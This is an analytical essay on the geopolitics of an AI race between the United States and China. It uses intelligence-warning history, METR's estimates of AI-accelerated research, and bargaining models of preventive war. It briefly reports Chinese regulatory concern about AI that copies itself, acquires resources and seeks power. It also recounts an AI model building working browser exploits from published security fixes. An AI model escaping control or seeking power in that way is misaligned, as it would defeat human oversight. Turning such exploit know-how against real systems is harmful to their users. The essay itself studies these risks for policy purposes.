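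Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, later said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow demanded them. Moscow then took the reports as confirmation. The officers would have sent such reports whether or not an attack was coming, so the likelihood ratio was close to one and the reports should hardly have changed anyone's mind. Reports from different capitals were also less independent than they looked, because the officers were all answering the same questionnaire.

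In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack. An intelligence service that ordered its officers to find signs of an American AI breakaway could easily raise a false alarm too, because American executives regularly announce that a breakaway is coming.

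### How Beijing reads American AI

The fullest recent statement of Chinese official concern about AI is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on September 13, 2026. His ministry runs China's foreign intelligence and secret police. Chen opens by calling AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" (English version by Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). He then lists six risks, with threats to political security first, followed by AI-assisted hacking, espionage and data leaks, foreign monopoly, damage to social governance, and changes in warfare.

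Chen takes American capabilities seriously. He names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen does not claim anyone has used them against China. The Chinese text, carried by the financial news site JRJ in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), attributes the models to "American technology companies". In the same sentence, Chen warns that "some countries and organisations" can find software flaws in bulk and link them into attacks. He does not distinguish there between what a private American company has built and what a foreign state can do with it.

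Chen is also suspicious of how the leading states use their advantage, and writes that they invoke national security to restrict other countries' access to technology through trade blacklists, export controls and closed systems. He also writes that the side whose algorithms allow finer perception and more precise strikes will take the initiative on the battlefield, and cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran as an example.

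Chen ranks the risks of AI differently from how they are usually ranked in American debates. In a column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke points out that his essay does not mention human extinction and that he worries most about social stability. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, similarly argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the Communist Party's need to stay in control. A government with these priorities might react more strongly to an American system that could flood China with convincing propaganda than to one that had begun to automate research.

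Some influential Chinese writers doubt that AI could ever fully surpass people. Wang Weiguang, who holds a senior post in China's main political advisory body, made this case in an article in the journal *Marxist Philosophy*, which Cowhig translated in *2026: Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy* (2026). Wang accepts that AI can greatly exceed human thought and take over more and more of its work. But he thinks AI will struggle to replace human thought completely, because human thought grows out of social life and practice and keeps developing. He is also confident that people can control what they create. An official who shared this view would start out thinking a breakaway unlikely and would need a great deal of evidence to consider it more likely.

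China's internet regulator is less confident. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that a safety framework from September 2024 already covered AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, which is close to what American writers mean by an intelligence explosion. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that in the same speech he urged countries to oppose placing one's own security above that of others.

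The army has a more practical concern. Zhang Xicheng, writing in the military newspaper PLA Daily in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (2026), compares preparing for AI-enabled war to a quiz in which the fastest to answer wins. He warns that in new fields such as unmanned combat, a force that is even slightly slow will find it very hard to overtake later. Yet most of the article is about adopting the technology. Zhang complains that some units have received new equipment but still plan by old habits, and that advanced machines are only ornaments if they cannot share data. He fears falling behind in a long transformation of war, and says little to suggest that a single weapon would be decisive.

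These texts are public, so they show what the authorities are willing to let people read, and private assessments may be more or less alarmed. The texts describe American capabilities as real and express distrust of American intentions. They are much less settled on whether a lead could become decisive, so Beijing's response to an American breakaway may depend mostly on which view prevails. Chen seems aware of the need for better judgement. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that his proposals include an early-warning platform and more research into where AI is heading.

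Distrust also affects how Beijing interprets reassurance. When Anthropic called for AI development to slow down, the state newspaper Global Times described this as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. A Chinese analyst who expects American companies to seek an advantage will see evidence of that whether they speed up or propose restraint.

### Kreps and Brundage on ambiguity

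In a collection with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that ambiguity about AI is more dangerous than AI's power. She builds on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. If states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, they assume the worst, and striking early can look rational. Kreps cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Uncertainty about AI could be worse, because AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles.

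Kreps therefore considers the long approach to AGI the most dangerous period. She would shorten it by speeding up development, as long as governments and rival companies could see published evaluations, the scale of training and other signs of progress. She also expects AGI to reduce misunderstanding. It could model how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and rivals who ran simulations with shared assumptions might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move. She accepts that governments could trust such systems too much, and that a state disclosing its progress could lose out to one that hides it.

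Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the speed itself is dangerous. Companies in a close race cut corners on safety and security, and governments will do the same. Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas about deterrence and set up lines of communication, whereas the position in AI can change within weeks or months. A government that concluded it was about to lose its last chance to act could strike on incomplete information. Brundage calls this preemptive war, although by the usual definition it would be preventive. He also thinks that even knowing exactly where a rival's chips are would not be enough to ensure stability.

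Kreps's claim about information is better supported than her claim about speed. The model by Jelnov and colleagues supports her view that a better-informed state attacks less often, but it does not imply that faster progress makes a state better informed. It may do the opposite, because an independent second source takes time to find. If the leader moves from a rumoured breakthrough to a deployed system in three months, its rival may have to decide while its estimate is 17 percent, when another six months of work would have moved the estimate to 46 percent or back towards five. Kreps's timetable is also weak. She placed full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to outperform people at almost every valuable computer task by the end of 2027, and progress through 2026 has been much closer to his forecast. Competition also gives the leading laboratories reasons to keep their best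 models private, which removes the openness her argument requires.

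## How a state judges the time it has left to respond

The ministers put the chance of a breakaway at 17 percent. More evidence could raise or lower that estimate considerably, but collecting it takes months. Whether they can wait that long depends on how soon the rival's lead would become irreversible and how long their own government takes to act.

### Counting the months

A state's response window is the time it has to spare before no response could change the outcome. As a formula,

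W = T − (D + C + A),

where T is the time from the start of the breakaway until the outcome is settled, and D, C and A are the times the state needs to detect the threat, choose a response and carry it out.

The ministers can make a pessimistic estimate of T, the time they have left to respond, from their source's claim that each new model takes half as long to build as the last. If the latest model took a year, the next would take six months and the one after that three, so all future models together would take no more than 12 months. That is a reasonable worst case, though no real laboratory could keep halving its schedule forever.

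Suppose detection takes four months, the decision three and the response four, for a total of eleven. If T is twelve months, the state has one month to spare. If the latest model took only six months, T is also six months and the window is minus five. A four-month response would then have to start by the end of the second month to finish in time, but the state wouldn't detect the threat until the end of the fourth.

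A government has little control over T, but it can shorten the other three times. Delaney suggests drawing up contingency plans so that leaders have better options if they suddenly decide to halt a rival's project. Such plans might cut the time needed to decide from months to weeks. Hacking into the laboratory in advance could cut the time needed for sabotage, but a rival that discovered the intrusion would probably not accept that it was only a precaution.

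The window for each response also depends on how long that response takes. If a rival needs 12 months to break away and the state spends seven of them on detection and decision, any response that takes longer than five months will be too late. Uncertainty about T, the time the rival needs, matters even more. If ministers put T at 12 months, give or take six, a four-month response begun after the same seven months could finish anywhere from five months too late to seven months early.

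### How a lead grows

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when its AI systems begin to triple the pace of its research, while the follower continues at the old pace. Half a year later the leader has made 18 months' worth of progress at the old rate and the follower has made six. The gap is now 7 + 18 − 6 = 19 months. More generally, the gap after t months is

G = G₀ + (s − 1)t,

where G₀ is the starting gap and s is the leader's pace as a multiple of the follower's.

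Published comparisons would not show this at first, because for the first seven months the follower is still reaching levels that had already been reached before the leader sped up.

| Leader's pace | Months the follower needs to catch up, after half a year | The same, after a year | Published lag after half a year | Published lag after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
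| 1.4 times | 9.4 | 11.8 | 7 | 8.4 |
| 2 times | 13 | 19 | 7 | 9.5 |
| 3 times | 19 | 31 | 7 | 10.3 |

A government that followed only the published lag would think the gap was holding at seven months when it had in fact nearly tripled. But it is pessimistic to assume that the follower stays at its old pace. The follower could distil the leader's released models, steal unreleased ones or automate some of its own research. If it doubled its pace while the leader tripled, the gap after half a year would be 13 months instead of 19.

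### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI links this to reasoning models and to greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with six for non-reasoning models.

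In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, well above that trend. The record in June was about 162, so it rose 11 to 12 points in five months, roughly twice the usual pace. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that the score is "just one data point" on whether AI is accelerating AI research. But it puts a follower further behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157 in July, about four months behind the record at the trend pace. A developer still at that level in November would have been 14 months behind, although Moonshot has since released a stronger model.

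The closest outside study comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4.

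In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasons because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. A foreign intelligence service would want to see the same evidence.

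If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress also depends on more computing power for training, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour would have to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas run out first. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

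Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers would also give them more computing power. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

In this model, tripling software progress takes 7.4 times as much labour if computing power stays the same, but only three times as much if computing power also triples. Once Tadepalli includes the additional computing power, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

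A state that is behind needs to know whether its rival's speed-up comes mainly from AI researchers or depends on enormous amounts of computing power. If it comes mainly from AI researchers, stealing the model might give the state much of the benefit. If it depends on computing power, China would struggle to copy it, because China has received about 10 percent of the world's AI computing since 2022 and the United States 72 percent, according to Bogaart and colleagues. But a build-up of computing power is easier to see from outside.

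Extrapolating from METR's findings, Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent this. Both call the extrapolation naive. The newest models also still have clear weaknesses. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

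Progress at one leading company is probably about twice as fast as it was, and AI probably accounts for a good part of the increase. The evidence does not show whether the pace will double again, so for a government estimating T, both 12 months and several years are possible.

### Factories, testing and armies

A state needs time to turn a better model into a better army. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that physics, engineering, production and military exercises all come between an idea and its use. He thinks AGI's largest military effect may come from making a country's defence industry more efficient, which would mean settling difficult political and organisational disputes. Mueller, in the same collection, assumes that AGI would take more than a few years to spread widely through major economies and armed forces.

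The atomic bomb is a useful comparison because limited production kept the American arsenal small for much of the time that the United States held a large technical lead. The United States used the bomb three weeks after the first test, but it had only about 13 bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

Cyberattacks involve far less delay because the weapon is software. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, the published security fixes for the Firefox browser. The model worked out which flaws the fixes repaired and built working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. Many users would not yet have installed the fixes. A state that mainly fears an attack on its networks should therefore add very little to T for deployment.

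A delay between a rival's building a model and deploying weapons based on it gives a state more time to protect itself, but no more time to sabotage the training run. Suppose the rival will have a decisive model in month 12 and weapons based on it in month 36. A programme to protect power grids and disperse missiles takes 20 months. If detection takes four months and the decision takes three, the state has 36 − 4 − 3 − 20 = 9 months to spare. Sabotage has to be finished before month 12, because after that the rival can copy the model to other sites. Ministers who treat month 12 as the deadline for every response might attack while there is still time to protect the state.

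### The value of waiting

In his article for AI Frontiers, Arnold describes a government that suspects a rival is close to a breakthrough. It can wait for clearer information, or attack because it fears the rival's lasting dominance more than retaliation. Waiting is valuable only if new information could change the decision and would arrive in time to act on it.

An example shows how much patience this justifies. After two independent signals, the ministers put the chance of a breakaway at 46 percent. Acting on a false alarm would mean a loss of 10 units, and failing to stop a real breakaway would mean a loss of 30. Under the rule for acting on a warning, they should act at any probability above 10/(10 + 30), or 25 percent, so they should act now. The expected loss from acting is 5.4 units, since there is a 54 percent chance that the alarm is false.

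But an agent inside the laboratory could report in three months, and would be right 90 percent of the time whether or not a breakaway was under way. If the ministers wait and follow the agent's report, their expected cost falls to 1.9, provided that they can still act in three months. Let q be the chance that the window closes while they wait. Their expected cost is then

1.9 + 12.3q,

because a correct warning that comes too late saves nothing. Waiting is the better choice as long as q is below about 28 percent.

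The result depends heavily on how bad the ministers think a missed breakaway would be. If they put the harm at 100 units instead of 30, they should wait only if the chance of the window closing is below 1 percent. Leaders who believe that a rival's superintelligence would end their state's independence therefore have almost no reason to wait, even when excellent information is three months away. Expecting great harm from a false alarm has the opposite effect. If an unnecessary attack could start a nuclear war, a 46 percent chance of a breakaway may be far too low to justify attacking, and the ministers should keep collecting evidence.

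While they wait, the ministers can also secure their own networks, recruit more sources and prepare several responses. They lose little by doing so if the alarm is false. Some of these steps shorten D, C or A, which gives them more time to wait.

### No obvious moment to act

A state that plans to act when a rival crosses a red line must be able to tell when that happens, even if it announced the line in advance. Delaney argues that there is no single point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to justify an attack. Even recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, comes by degrees. The leader could also add computing power and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify a war.

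Anthropic's safety policy shows how hard this is. It sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed a separate early-warning threshold. METR reached this view months later, with access to private company data, so a foreign intelligence service could hardly expect to identify the exact day a threshold was crossed.

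Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Gradual progress by a rival makes it easy to delay. If the rival's lead grows by a month every month, waiting another four weeks always looks far safer than attacking. A government can make that choice 12 times in a row and then find that it is too late to act. Or it might notice the pattern halfway through and act on weak evidence because it no longer trusts itself to act later.

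### The most dangerous pace

Delaney writes that if AI advances very fast, China may not see a decisive American lead coming, and if it advances slowly, the United States may never gain one. A pace between the two, over months to years, would probably give China time to notice and respond. China would then have both a reason to attack and an opportunity, which suggests that the middle pace is the most dangerous.

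A government that acts only on evidence can respond during a breakaway only if it detects the breakaway before it is over. If its ministers need four months to do so, a breakaway that takes three months would end before they knew of it. One that takes a decade would give them time to build a chip industry, copy the leader's methods or negotiate. A large lead can still develop slowly, since a leader working 10 percent faster than its follower gains a year's lead over a decade. Delaney also notes that a shortage of computing power could keep China from competing even if it had the same models.

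If a breakaway took between four and 11 months, the ministers would learn of it before it was complete but too late to stop it. Since they would not know exactly how long the rival needed, fear might lead them to attack anyway and start a war that could no longer prevent the breakaway.

The claim is weakest for governments that act on expectations. A state that thinks a rival could complete a breakaway before it noticed has a reason to strike before seeing any sign of one. Arnold describes how this could spiral, with each state expecting to be attacked if its rival believes it is close to a breakaway, and so deciding to attack first. The fastest progress might therefore bring the most dangerous period forward, to a time when states have the least evidence.

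The claim that a rival's lead is most dangerous when it grows at a middling pace is mostly right about well-informed governments, but poorly informed ones could attack at any pace. If METR's central estimate is correct and the follower does not speed up, a seven-month gap would grow to 19 months in a year. The present pace is therefore in the dangerous range, because the follower would have time to notice the gap growing but far too little time to build a chip industry.

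### Japan in 1941

In 1941 Japan's leaders had to judge how much time they had left to act, and they had much better numbers than the ministers have. Japan bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the American government froze Japan's assets, and oil shipments soon stopped. Admiral Nagano Osami, chief of the naval general staff, told Emperor Hirohito that stocks would last two years, or 18 months if there was a war. In October he told a meeting of civilian and military leaders that the navy was using 400 tons of oil an hour.

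Japan also faced a deadline set by American shipbuilding. In 1940 Congress had voted to enlarge the US Navy by about 70 percent. Japanese naval doctrine held that a successful defence required a fleet at least roughly 70 percent the size of the American one. Japan's fleet was at about that ratio at the end of 1941, but its planners calculated that the ratio would fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944.

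Japan's government gave its diplomats until early October to reach a settlement and later extended the deadline to the end of November. Winter weather would soon make landings in South-East Asia harder, and Japan was using up more of its oil with every month of talks. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and began its advance on the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

Japan's calculations about oil and ships were broadly sound, but they showed only that a war in 1943 would go worse than a war in 1941, not that Japan could win in 1941. Nagano had admitted to the emperor in July that he was not certain of victory. In August a government institute had simulated a war with the United States and concluded that Japan would lose. Japan's leaders could have given up their conquests in return for oil, but many feared that a stronger United States would then demand more, an example of the commitment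 problem. Mueller cites their decision as an act of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel the same way.

American controls on chips resemble the oil embargo on Japan, since in both cases the stronger state restricts something its rival cannot easily replace. But China's chips would keep working for years after the last delivery, whereas Japan's ships burned its oil. The Japanese could also count their oil and the ships under construction in American yards. The ministers have nothing comparable to count, so they could feel the same pressure to attack because they had badly misjudged their deadline.

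## Why a sudden shift in power can make bargaining fail

Japan and the United States fought for almost four years after Pearl Harbor, and both would have been better off reaching the same settlement without fighting. That is true of any war, because fighting kills people and destroys things that one side or the other could have kept. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments that know this still fail to settle beforehand. His framing has become standard. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, write that political scientists now understand war as a failure of bargaining, and that this view has replaced the older one in widely used textbooks.

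### Why a peaceful bargain should exist

Suppose two states dispute something worth 10 units. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would do 2 units of damage to each. Fighting is therefore worth 10 × 0.5 − 2 = 3 to each state, and both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 3. If one state had an 80 percent chance of winning, fighting would be worth 6 to it and 0 to the other, and they could still agree on a division that gave the stronger state between 6 and 10. The odds of winning change which divisions both states would accept, but some acceptable division exists as long as war would damage them both.

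Many familiar explanations of war are therefore incomplete. A government may expect to gain more from a war than it would lose, and no world government can stop it from attacking, but neither fact explains why its rival doesn't offer it a deal it would prefer to war. Fearon thinks rational governments fail to reach such deals for two main reasons.

The first reason bargaining can fail is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to misrepresent them. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their chances added up to well over 100 percent, and Russia refused to compromise. Japan could not easily correct the mistake. The Russians had no reason to believe its claims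 about the quality of its army, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, they could have prepared. A state with a powerful AI hacking system would have the same difficulty. It could prove its strength by revealing the software flaws it had found, but its rival would then fix them.

A bargain can also fail because one side will later have the power and the incentive to break it. This is called the commitment problem, and it can arise even if both governments know the odds of victory and understand each other's aims perfectly. Fearon writes that the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it never expects an invasion.

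Two states can't both be first to superintelligence, so they can't divide the prize. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that peace is still possible when a prize is indivisible. The two sides could draw lots, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser could ignore the result, which is again a commitment problem.

### When the state behind should fight

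In an AI race, the state that is behind is in the position of Fearon's declining state. Even if its economy and army are growing, its chance of winning a war falls as the leader's AI improves.

Suppose the stake is worth 1 to it in every period, and a period is a year. The discount factor d is the present value of one unit received a year from now. The whole stake, held forever, is then worth 1 + d + d² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − d). The state would win a war today with probability p, the winner keeps the stake for good, and the war costs the state c once. Fighting now is worth

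p/(1 − d) − c.

If the state does not fight, its chance of winning falls to r next year and stays there. From then on, the leader has to offer only as much as the state could get by fighting at those worse odds, which is r/(1 − d) − c, or nothing if that figure is negative. The most the leader can do to prevent a war now is to give up the whole of this year's stake, worth 1. The state therefore fights if

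p/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × max(0, r/(1 − d) − c).

With d = 0.9, the whole future stake is worth 10. If p is 0.5 and c is 2, fighting now is worth 3.

| Chance of winning from next year | Best peace the leader can offer | Share of this year's stake needed to prevent war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.70 | 30% | Peace |
| 45% | 3.25 | 75% | Peace |
| 42% | 2.98 | 102% | War |
| 10% | 1.00 | 300% | War |

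The leader can compensate the state for a fall of five percentage points, but not quite for a fall of eight. For that, the leader would have to give up more than there is to divide this year, and the state would not believe a promise to give the rest later.

Even so, both sides would do better with a lasting agreement than with war. If the damage from war would also be 2 for the leader, fighting is worth 3 to each side. A permanent division that gave the state behind 40 percent of the stake every year would be worth 4 to it and 6 to the leader. The leader may sincerely promise this division, but once the other state's chance of winning has fallen to 10 percent, that state can no longer credibly threaten to fight, and the leader gains by keeping the whole stake.

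The losses from war matter as much as the size of the shift. If c, the state's loss from fighting, is above 4, fighting now is worth less than 1. The leader can always offer 1, so peace holds however far the state's chances fall. A loss of 4 is 40 percent of everything at stake, and most governments would lose far more than that in a full nuclear war. On this reasoning, a nuclear power would start a preventive war against another only if it expected to keep the war limited, or if it valued what it stood to lose from the shift about as highly as what a nuclear war would destroy.

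A shift can also cause war when it is only possible. Let q be the probability that the state's chance of winning falls to 10 percent next year, and suppose it otherwise stays at 50 percent. The best available peace is then worth

1 + 0.9 × 3 × (1 − q) = 3.7 − 2.7q,

which is less than 3 when q is above about 26 percent. On the ministers' estimates after two independent signals, the chance of a ruinous shift is about 14 percent (0.46 × 0.3), so they would do better to bargain.

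### Why speed matters

Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power explain several seemingly different kinds of war. In a preventive war, the shift comes from a rival's growth. When striking first gives a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike, so its own prospects drop at once. A concession can also shift power if the thing conceded helps win wars. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because it expected him to use them to demand more. A government under pressure to give up its best chips would likewise worry that its rival would use them to demand more.

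In Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when the shift in one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, meaning what is left after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. His simplest case concerns states that care almost as much about the future as the present. If s is the fall in one side's chance of winning and k is the fraction of the stake that war destroys, the declining state fights when

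s(1 − k) > k.

If war destroys a fifth of the stake, the fall must be more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, no fall is large enough.

The same total decline can be peaceful if it is slow. Suppose the state's chance of winning falls from 50 to 10 percent in eight yearly steps instead of one. The leader has to give up 75 percent of the stake in the first year, 70 percent in the second, and five points less each year after that. It can make each of these offers because none exceeds the whole stake. Once the state's chance of winning reaches 20 percent, its threat to attack is worthless and it gets nothing, but attacking was never better than accepting the leader's offer that year.

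If a state's decline takes six months, the leader can hand over only about half a year's worth of what they are disputing before the declining state's position collapses. By speeding up the decline, automated AI research could therefore make war more likely even if it left the final balance of power unchanged.

### Hidden projects and uncertain timing

A state usually chooses to invest in the weapons that shift the balance of power. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that if others can observe this choice perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace holds. If they can't, the state may be tempted to build in secret and confront its rival with the finished weapons. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, as in the game of Jelnov and colleagues.

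States can see only part of a rival's AI development, so a threat of war might deter the construction of a giant data centre without deterring a laboratory from handing its research to AI systems. Because AI companies also invest for commercial reasons, a state that wanted to deter all such investment would have to threaten war over another country's ordinary business.

The timing of a breakthrough is also uncertain. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) analyse two states that may acquire a new military technology in any period, through luck as well as effort. They find that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, likely and lasting. In their main case, the state that already has the technology attacks to stop its rival from getting it. They suggest this is why Maori tribes in New Zealand who had obtained muskets from European ships in the early 19th century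 attacked tribes who had none. A state that leads in AI might have the same motive. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge preventive war improbable, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

When the danger grows over time, a government has reason to put off war and keep watching. Suppose the chance of a ruinous shift in power is 5 percent in the first year, then 10, 20 and 30 percent in the next three. If the state behind attacks only when the chance for the coming year exceeds 26 percent, it waits three years and attacks at the start of the fourth. By then there is a 32 percent chance that the shift has already happened. A project can therefore succeed because it finishes earlier than its rival expects, and its government gains by hiding how close the project is to finishing.

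Bas and Coe think this helps explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. American intelligence expected a Soviet test by 1953 and considered one unlikely in 1951 or 1952, so leaders thought they could wait. The Soviets tested their first bomb in 1949. The losses expected from a war and moral objections to starting one could also explain the decision, and Bas and Coe accept that they can't tell from their model which mattered most.

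In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, a later model, Bas and Coe (2016) assume that a state sees the progress of a rival's nuclear programme imperfectly. The state waits until the programme seems close to success, and chance then produces surprise successes, crises and sometimes mistaken wars. Better monitoring can encourage a programme, probably because a state that trusts its intelligence can safely wait longer before attacking. Debs and Monteiro's result about perfect transparency is therefore a poor guide to small improvements in intelligence, which are all that governments are likely to get with AI. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* includes sabotage among the measures that may backfire.

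War can even break out before either side has the technology, but Bas and Coe expect this to be rare unless both know roughly what it will do. Most inventions change the balance of power only slightly, so states with no better information should expect the next one to do the same. This implies that uncertainty about what AGI will do should make war less likely, whereas Kreps considers ambiguity more dangerous than AI's power. Bas and Coe's reasoning applies if officials think of AGI as one more invention, but uncertainty does much less to prevent war if they already see AGI as a possible decisive weapon, as some of those quoted in the American debate do.

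### Bargaining over power itself

A leader whose promises nobody believes could give up some of the capability that worries its rival. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) adds this possibility to the standard model and finds that two states with full information never fight, however large or fast the shift would have been. Giving up power leaves the leader less able to demand better terms later, so its promise is easier to believe.

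In the running example, the leader would have to limit its advantage so that the trailing state kept slightly more than a 42 percent chance of winning. The leader would then expect about 7, even after giving up all of this year's stake, compared with 3 from war, so it should be eager to agree.

Governments have made such bargains. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the removal from Cuba of Soviet missiles that would have strengthened Moscow's position once operational. In 1987 they agreed to give up their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Fearon mentions an older practice in which European states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains.

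Chadefaux thinks these negotiations can fail because of third parties, domestic politics or fungibility, which means that the same resource brings both wealth and military power. All three problems apply to AI. A limit that satisfied China might weaken the United States against Russia, and American companies and their investors would resist it. The chips that could run a cyberattack are also used to design drugs and write software, so giving up the military advantage would mean giving up much of the economic benefit.

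Bas and Coe are even more doubtful that transfers can prevent war. They argue that if a technology is powerful enough to cause war, the transfers needed to compensate for it would threaten the survival of the state that made them. Smaller transfers would be acceptable only in cases that would have been peaceful anyway.

That objection is stronger for territory than for computing power. A state that gives up a province may lose the means to defend the rest, whereas one that shares or switches off some of its chips can keep everything else. Chips are also easy to divide. A copy of the leading model is less suitable as a concession, because a rival either has it or doesn't, and it will be out of date within months if the leader keeps improving its own.

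### Where AI strains the model

Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker, but private companies build most advanced AI, and a government may be unable to promise restraint on their behalf. Politicians also have interests of their own. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose war if victory would help it keep office, even when the country as a whole would prefer to settle, because the faction would get a larger share of a smaller total. Leaders who expected to lose office for letting a rival pull ahead might take a risk that their citizens would reject.

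Powell notes that the permanent cost of deterring a rival can be a reason to attack it. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of staying ready for a Soviet nuclear attack might eventually force the United States into war or some form of dictatorship. If a state that was behind in AI had to rebuild its defences after every new model, it could face the same problem sooner.

The model also assumes that both sides know the current and future odds of winning a war, but no one knows how much a breakaway in AI would change the outcome. Suppose the leader thinks its rival's chance of winning will fall only to 45 percent. It offers three quarters of this year's stake and expects the rival to accept. But if the rival expects its chance to fall to 10 percent, it will refuse even the whole stake. Each side has calculated correctly from its own estimate, and they go to war because they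 disagree about what AI can do.

The least plausible assumption is that a war settles matters for good. An attack on data centres would probably only delay the leader. Suppose the state behind has an even chance of winning, and victory gives it the whole stake until the leader rebuilds and nothing afterwards. With a cost of 2, victory would have to delay the leader by at least nine years for fighting to be worth more than the 1 unit on offer for peace. Even if an attack were certain to succeed, the delay would have to last four years. Chip factories might take that long to replace, but trained models and research methods can survive as copies, and other states could sell the leader new equipment. On this calculation, low-cost sabotage is more attractive than war because a much shorter delay would make it worthwhile.

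The model also assumes that the leader will use its future strength to take as much as it can. *Hedging for Better Bets* instead considers states that are unsure whether their interests conflict. It argues that a declining state can respond with limited containment, which gives a hostile rival less reason to pretend to be friendly. Cooperation then becomes good evidence of friendly aims, so the declining state has no need to attack even when the shift is large.

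Fearon's model helps show which changes would make war more or less attractive, but it can't predict whether a particular war will break out. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether war starts in a given case.

### Delaney on superintelligence

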